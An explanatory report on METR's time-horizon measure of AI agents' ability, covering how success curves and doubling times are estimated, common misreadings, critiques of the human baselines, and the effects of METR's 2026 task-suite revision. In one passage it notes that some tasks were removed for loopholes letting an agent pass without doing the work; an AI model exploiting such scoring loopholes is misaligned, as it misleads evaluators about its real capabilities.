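# How forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete should be stated and read for policy

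## What it means to say that an AI can do a two-hour task

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in terms of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) set out the measure and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (the doubling time) since 2019.

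METR tests AI agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

Kwa and colleagues chose human time because benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, often saturate. Benchmark builders often pick problems that current models get wrong, but newer models soon get nearly all of them right, and scores no longer distinguish the best models. Human time can be used to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which no single benchmark could usefully do. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), called human time a common currency for very different kinds of task and took the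 clear trend line as a sign that METR was measuring something real.

Forecasters therefore had a line they could extend, and officials had a number they could understand without knowing any benchmark. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, which records rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. They also report that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advised policymakers with time for only one indicator that "it should arguably be this chart". Many AI developers had also promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities,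 so they needed a way to measure them. METR likewise uses the figure to assess risk. In late 2025, it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond earlier models, partly because the model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes lay on the existing trend.

### From passes and failures to a curve

Task length is the time a skilled human takes to complete a task, or an expert's estimate of that time. It does not measure how long the AI spends. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks in its collection, called the task suite, and each timed attempt is a human baseline. The task length is about a minute for looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, 56 minutes for writing a script that converts data from one format to another when the programmer must infer the rules, and eight hours for speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code.

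An agent then attempts each of the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure according to a rule called the success criterion. Code that passes the program's checks counts as a success even if a colleague would have rejected it.

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. The success curve, p(t), gives the probability that a given agent completes a task of length t from the suite. For a chosen reliability q, such as 0.5 or 0.8, the q-horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = q. Nguyen and Fithian write it as the inverse function p⁻¹(q), which requires the curve to keep falling as t increases. If an agent did better on four-hour tasks than on two-hour ones, a single q could have more than one horizon.

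METR assumes a particular shape for the curve, the logistic:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which are 1 when success and failure are equally likely and 4 when the agent succeeds four times in five. METR fits a and b separately for each agent. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b, so b sets the steepness of the curve. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon as one of the two fitted numbers.

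Exam boards have long used a similar equation, from item response theory, to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from who gets which questions right. The scale for these estimates has no natural unit. METR replaced estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to do a task, so it can express an AI's ability in minutes.

This substitution assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. It held fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, though both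 multiply their horizon by ten.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example, though later models have passed it. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it issues with a model, rounds this to 2 hours 15 minutes and lists 1 hour 30 minutes for the earlier model o3. A forum thread from the same month, *tdko's shortform*, lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes.

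Two points are enough to fix the curve. At 80% reliability the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.454 doublings. So b = 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.565 per doubling, and a is about 4.01. The formula then gives a probability for any task length:

| Task length | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
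| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours | 53% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's odds of completing a task fall by about 43% with each doubling of the task's length, both below and above its 137-minute horizon. By this curve, it would fail a third of one-hour tasks and complete a quarter of eight-hour ones. This gradual decline makes the measure easy to misdescribe. The research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures on its page *METR Time Horizons*, which explains the method correctly but also describes a model's value as based on "the longest task that the model can complete".

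The percentages in the table look more exact than they are. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from about one hour to four and a half, and tdko's thread gives 8 to 65 minutes for its 80% horizon. The percentages also depend on the choice of a logistic curve. A METR (2026) analysis from March found that the fit depends heavily on how agents do on very easy tasks and tends to be too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For models that were recent at the time, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Thomas Kwa, in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, adds that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Because the curve has only two parameters, better results on the hardest tasks can lower it. When METR measured GPT-5 again on a larger suite of tasks, the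 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The 26% for eight-hour tasks is best read as a point on a fitted curve, not as a measured success rate.

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent can do half of them, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the organisation's current results, reports that the truth lies between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group, and users may be unable to tell beforehand which group a task belongs to.

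### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though many people take it to mean that the agent works unattended for two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Writing for METR, Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Running time would be a poor measure of ability because anyone could extend it by making a model run very slowly, as a commenter in tdko's thread pointed out in response to Anthropic's publicity about a model working continuously for 30 hours.

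The figure comes from a suite of mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so it doesn't cover everything a person might do at a desk in two hours. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth but from very different starting points. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes. A horizon quoted without its field could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for the work a reader has in mind.

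The two hours in a "two-hour task" are the time a skilled person needs with little or no prior context. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Context can make a very large difference. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One bug took 81 minutes for a contractor and 5 for a maintainer. If those ratios held more widely, a two-hour task would take the person whose job it is about 7 to 24 minutes. A few issues from one organisation are too few to establish the ratio, but there is little reason to doubt that people who already know the code work faster.

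An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can take over an eight-hour working day. Besides context and field, METR cites the fact that most jobs involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no program can score. METR's test tasks are "cleaner", and agents do worse on messy ones. Kwa also warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

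A long task is also different from many short ones. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the problems and finish in an hour. The same goes for searching ten million words for a few sentences. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

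### From a horizon to a forecast

A horizon describes one agent. To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in fitting the success curves. The method would have shown a plateau had there been one, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models. Once someone has a doubling time D, the projection is simple:

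H(d) = H0·2^(d/D)

Here H0 is the horizon at the start and H(d) is the horizon after a time d. d and D must be in the same unit, and both horizons must refer to the same reliability and the same kind of task. The formula holds only if D stays constant.

In a worked example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, and calculate when a model would reach one working month, which they set at 167 hours. That is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, a model would get there 4.8 years after o1. If they had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, reaching a month would take one more doubling, and the date would slip by 0.6 years. But if the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

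An error in the starting point therefore shifts a forecast far less than an error in the doubling time, and the doubling time depends on which years the trend line covers. On its original task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days from all models since 2019 and 109 days from those released since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, a forecast of when the horizon will reach one month is December 2028 with the 196-day doubling time and June 2027 with the 109-day one.

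## METR's 2025 claim that task length doubles every seven months

The seven-month doubling time is based on 170 tasks, about 800 timed human attempts and 11 leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first reported it in March 2025, as 212 days. A later revision added OpenAI's o3 to the models and the word "Software" to the title, and changed the doubling time to 207 days.

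### From 170 tasks to one number

Kwa and colleagues drew their tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, already existed. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and AI models from before 2023 failed nearly all tasks of that length. The team therefore wrote a third collection of much shorter tasks, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions).

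| Collection | Tasks | Task length | Content | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work | METR staff |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | Contractors for 76 tasks, researchers' estimates for 21 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine learning research | Fixed time limit |

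One SWAA task is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. The answer is credentials.txt, which a person can find in a few seconds. One RE-Bench task starts with a working program that trains a language model further on new data. The person or agent has to make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does, and the score depends on how long the new version takes to train on a thousand examples.

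The HCAST contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is far too much for a two-second task.

When people had succeeded at a task, Kwa and colleagues took its length to be the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would, and it also predicted the AI results better.

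METR did not count failed attempts when calculating a task's length, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. METR used a different rule for RE-Bench because everyone had the same eight hours. It set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours and used the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Some HCAST tasks are close variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. With this weighting, nine crosswords count as much as three unrelated tasks. They then derived the doubling time from the success curves and the trend line. The two ends of the line allow a rough check. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 59 minutes in February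 2025. That is nearly eleven doublings in six years, or one every 6.7 months.

The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by re-estimating the doubling time 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from their data. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the agents' runs, but not for error in the times humans need to complete the tasks.

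The earliest part of the trend depends almost entirely on SWAA. GPT-2 could not run in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every longer task. This seems fair, since the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them. When they left out SWAA and used only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 191 days. With models from 2024 alone, it was about three months, but they warned against extrapolating from so few models.

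### The forecast of month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month, partly because new employees start to be productive after roughly that long. They write in their abstract that if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks", the trend leads within five years to AI systems "capable of automating many software tasks that currently take humans a month".

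Later in the paper, Kwa and colleagues state that the forecast is for a horizon at 50% reliability, with a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued instead, half the probability would fall in 2027 and early 2028. These ranges account only for noise in the past data, not for the chance that the trend changes or doesn't hold for real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

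*Nature* headlined its article "AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks". The article's sentence about month-long tasks gave the 50% success rate and the 2029 date but left out that the forecast covered only software tasks. METR's researchers also shortened the claim under their main chart, where they wrote that, in under a decade, agents would complete "a large fraction" of software tasks that take humans days or weeks. They did not specify the fraction.

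The claim was still being misstated in November 2026, when METR published new results in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of that post, mentions that people often misinterpreted the original plot. But it describes that plot as showing that the length of tasks models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. This omits the 50% success rate and gives the wrong doubling time, which was seven months. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

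### Why an exponential, and what happens on messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves for the growth of the horizon. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes every year, an exponential multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, and a hyperbolic curve speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly, while the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, gives the figure as 0.98.

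A fit this good is strong evidence against linear growth, but much weaker evidence about future growth. Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves because 11 models were too few to fit them reliably. They also pointed out that an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early part, so their data could not show whether or when growth would plateau. A reanalysis of METR's newer, revised figures, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves about equally well, although the curves give different forecasts.

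Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 properties that make work messy, such as a limited resource that cannot be replaced, surroundings that change while the agent works, or mistakes that cannot be undone. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

However, the messier and tidier halves of the tasks showed much the same trend. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But even the messier half was fairly tidy. The average messiness score across all the tasks was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Automatic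 scoring also could not show whether an expert would have accepted the work.

### The people who set the times

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart "cannot be saved". His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. However, messier tasks also tend to be longer, so length explains part of the low score, and a single success rate would not have shown how fast AI was improving.

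He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which were probably in the models' training data. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in METR's paper, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions.

Witkin mainly criticizes the human baselines. METR found its contractors mostly through its employees' professional contacts. Across all of HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, and Witkin estimates that METR's study had around three completion times from successful attempts per task. He considers the group far too small and too narrowly drawn to represent "humans" or even software engineers.

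Witkin objects even more strongly to how contractors were paid. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so taking longer earned them more. Anyone who succeeded also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received a second bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most contractors would still have earned more by working slowly.

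A simple example suggests that he is partly right. A contractor earning $80 an hour on a task that takes three hours on average could win a speed bonus of $240. With three equally good contractors, the chance of winning is one in three, so the bonus has an expected value of $80. An extra hour of work also pays $80 and doesn't rule out winning, so a contractor with no other task to go to would gain a little by slowing down. If another task were waiting, the contractor would gain by finishing, because the new task also pays by the hour and offers new bonuses. Kwa and colleagues report the opposite problem, that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

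The evidence that the contractors were slow for other reasons is better. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port. Witkin also points out that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers, and argues that horizons based on contractors' times exaggerate how much engineering labour an AI could replace.

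METR did not comment before Witkin's essay appeared, but Thomas Kwa, who co-authored the chart, gives METR's side in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. He accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the contractors, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He defends leaving out failed attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that the most important thing was to make them consistently.

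This defence is stronger for the trend than for the horizons. Witkin's criticism largely stands for anyone who wants to know whether an AI can replace two hours of a particular engineer's work, because the answer depends heavily on the engineer.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that bend it

Suppose that every human time is too long by the same factor, k. On a logarithmic scale this adds the same amount, log k, to the length of every task and therefore to the horizon of every model. The whole line moves up, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same. Correcting the error would delay any forecast date by

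D·log2(k)

where D is the doubling time. If all the times were ten times too long, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 212 days each. For errors of 5 to 18 times it would be 1.3 to 2.4 years.

The slope changes only if the proportional error depends on the length of the task. For example, suppose the true time is proportional to the measured time raised to a power c. If the measured doubling time is D, the true doubling time is D/c. Real progress is therefore slower than it looks if c is less than 1, because the length of long tasks is exaggerated more than that of short ones, and faster if c is greater than 1.

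Witkin thinks expertise probably saves proportionally more time on long tasks, because very short tasks cannot get much shorter, while people with the right expertise might finish long ones much faster. If, for illustration, specialists took as long as METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but only a fifth as long on eight-hour tasks, c would be about 0.74 and the doubling time would be about 287 days instead of 212. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would fall from 59 minutes to 20. A one-month horizon would arrive 7 years after that model's release instead of 4.3, in early 2032 instead of mid-2029.

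Kwa and colleagues found a real case of a distorted trend when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Its task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues that annotators had put at under 15 minutes and the analysis counted as 3.9 minutes each. They averaged 132 minutes on two issues in the one-to-four-hour category, which the analysis counted as 120 minutes each. Judged by the contractors' times, the estimates were about eight times too low for the short issues and nearly right for the long ones.

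This made early models look much worse than they were by those standards but hardly affected later ones. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both from 2024, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's own tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling times were 104 days on METR's tasks and 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

The annotators had in mind an engineer who knew the code, and using that person's time instead of a contractor's made the trend steeper, the reverse of what Witkin expects. METR's comparison with its own engineers, which he cites, points the same way. On three issues that took the engineers 5 minutes, contractors needed 14 to 19 times as long. On the one issue that took an engineer 20 minutes, the contractor needed five to six times as long, and the solution still wasn't good enough to use. Time spent reading instructions also inflates short tasks more than long ones,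 which may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found so little difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. There are only a handful of measurements, none on tasks that take a specialist a whole day, but so far they give more reason to think the true doubling time is shorter than seven months than longer.

Some commenters on Witkin's essay defended the trend by noting that other benchmarks show similar growth. In the discussion at Transformer, he replied that those benchmarks share METR's faults because annotators guessed many of the task times and AI companies train their models for all of the tests. He is right about the guessed times in SWE-bench Verified. If the benchmarks have similar errors, their agreement is only weak evidence for the trend.

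Witkin is also right that METR's published confidence interval ignores uncertainty in the human times. Kwa and colleagues tested random errors separately by multiplying each task's length by a random factor based on how much people's times varied. The choice of tasks and the variation between runs affected the forecast more than these errors did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tested the uncertainty more fully. It reanalysed the data, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks that no contractor had completed and whose length METR had estimated.

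The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider, whereas Witkin had expected the uncertainty in the human times to be "enormous". Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that, and METR's method discards this information. A rise of this size would take GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 3 hours.

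ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if the contractors as a group were unusually slow or fast. If the group differed from the people one has in mind by as much as individual contractors typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 212 days per doubling, that would shift a forecast by about eight and a half months. This calculation doesn't resolve Witkin's complaint about recruitment, however, because we can't tell how much the people METR found through its own contacts differ as a group from other engineers by measuring how much they differ from one another.

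*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failed attempts differently and finds a much faster trend. It compares AI with the success rate of METR's own contractors, which falls as tasks get longer, rather than with a fixed 50% success rate. By this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

METR had a good reason not to measure progress this way. Its usual method gives the contractors a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, GPT-5 would already have been ahead of them in August 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because many people gave up on tasks to move to better-paid ones. The 1.9-month figure probably reflects those decisions to give up as well as progress in AI.

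ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which nobody outside METR can check. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical contractor, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, but there may be little data for the longest tasks. In its January 2026 revision of the task suite, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

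## The January 2026 revision: same models, different trend

On 29 January 2026 METR changed its task suite, and its estimate of recent progress increased even though the models were mostly the same. The horizon of the leading models released since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which METR named Time Horizon 1.1.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. All the added tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original study, and they had since passed its quality checks. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

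The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with human times fell from 6 to 5. The larger suite narrowed the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model from November 2025, lowering the top from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval does not account for error in the estimated task lengths, which are rough. METR later checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and calculated that 80% are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* complains that, for one task its writer contributed, METR's data gave the easy version 18 hours and the hard version 10.

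### Older models fell and newer ones rose

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. It lists old and new 50% horizons side by side for seven of them:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
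| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision lowered the early end of the trend line and raised the late end, making the line steeper. Opus 4.5 came out 749 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Over that period, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite, or once every 147 days, and 6.5 times on the new suite, or once every 116 days.

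Nearly all of that difference comes from GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, or 1.2 doublings. Opus 4.5's estimate rose by half an hour, which is only 0.15 doublings. Progress between the two models therefore looks faster mainly because the estimate for the older one fell. GPT-4's new horizon is also the only one of the seven that lies outside its old confidence interval.

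GPT-4's horizon is an unreliable starting point for a trend in any case. Both versions of the estimate are in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that a small difference in ability changes the horizon a lot. When they allowed for this, the horizons of models between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. A model's horizon depends on how hard tasks of a given length are for AI. GPT-4's horizon falls if the added short tasks are harder for AI than the old short ones, and GPT-5's rises if the added long tasks are easier than old ones of the same stated length. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so the mixture could change between versions. It considers the new suite enough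 of an improvement to justify a slight change in what is measured. That seems fair, but it means that a doubling time since 2023 is defined only for a specified set of tasks.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. Two suites that share so many tasks should give closer results.

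A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, without the 34 tasks that are public. The estimate fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed the model's high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%.

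### The software around the model

METR also switched the system that runs its tests from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 changed by 7% or less.

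GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria than under Inspect, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that the two models were sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. But for the three models METR compared on the new tasks, Vivaria and Inspect gave nearly the same results. Moving o3 to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks had a much larger effect, raising o3's horizon from 78 minutes to about two hours when both suites were run in Inspect.

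The system's effect is small, but it can still change a trend's slope if it falls mainly on an early model. From GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Opus 4.5, the doubling time on the old tasks is 113 days under Vivaria and 102 days under Inspect. Chance could easily account for this 11-day difference.

METR's general-purpose scaffolds may also limit how well the models perform, since AI companies have put far more work into their own coding tools. In February 2026 METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither tool was significantly better than the scaffold METR normally used for that model. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat the usual scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, barely changed its horizon in Claude Code.

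One reason may be that companies design these tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. Scaffolds seem to be a minor source of error for these two models, but METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specifically for Codex.

### Three windows and three forecasts

The choice of starting year changes the trend even more than the choice of tasks. The table shows METR's doubling times for three windows on both suites, and what each implies for the horizon one year after Opus 4.5:

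| Models released since | Old suite | One year on, from 289 minutes | New suite | One year on, from 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 93 hours |

These are all 50% horizons. In the last row, for example, METR's unrounded doubling time is 88.6 days, so the horizon doubles 4.12 times in a year. That multiplies it by about 17.4, from 320 minutes to 93 hours. The horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in February 2027 on the trend since 2024, September 2027 on the trend since 2023, and July 2028 on the trend since 2019.

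Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about 20% for the two later windows, and moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 shortened it by more than half. Both effects are larger than the 10% limit that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times.

The trend since 2019 looks unaffected by the revision, but METR didn't rerun its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR combined their old horizons with the new horizons of later models, so the first years of the trend line were bound to stay the same. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

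Two forecasters soon shortened their estimates of the current doubling time in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one from 5.5 months to 4 and the other from 5.5 to 4.5. Their reasons included the faster trend on METR's new suite and the fact that new models had kept to the fast trend since 2024.

### A change of pace or a choice made afterwards

One objection to starting in 2024 is that people chose that year after seeing the data. Any noisy series has stretches that are steeper than the whole, and someone who picks the steepest will overestimate future growth. The estimate also rests on few models. The new suite covers 11 models that were the best available when they came out, compared with 17 on the old suite, and starting in 2024 excludes the GPT-4 versions from 2023. METR published a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none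 for the doubling time since 2024.

However, METR's first paper, in March 2025, had already reported a doubling time of about four months for 2024–2025. The models that now give this fast trend the most support came out later, so they provide a fair test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. From there, doubling every four months gives 144 minutes by GPT-5's release and 271 minutes by Opus 4.5's. Doubling every 212 days, the original long-run figure, gives 96 and 137 minutes. METR measured 138 and 289 minutes on the old suite.

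Hindsight can't explain a match that close. But the match covers only two models, and their confidence intervals were wide enough to include the slower forecasts too.

Some of the acceleration could come from errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if these estimates are systematically wrong. Random errors would have a similar effect, because the longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this and found little effect on models before Opus 4.5, but a possible reduction of about 30% in the horizons of the best models, with anything from 0 to 60% plausible.

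If Opus 4.5's horizon were 30% shorter, the doubling time since the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would rise from 116 days to 126. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only nine months before Opus 4.5, would rise from 113 days to 144. Measurement errors on the suite's longest tasks could therefore account for much of the apparent speed within 2025 but little of the growth since 2023.

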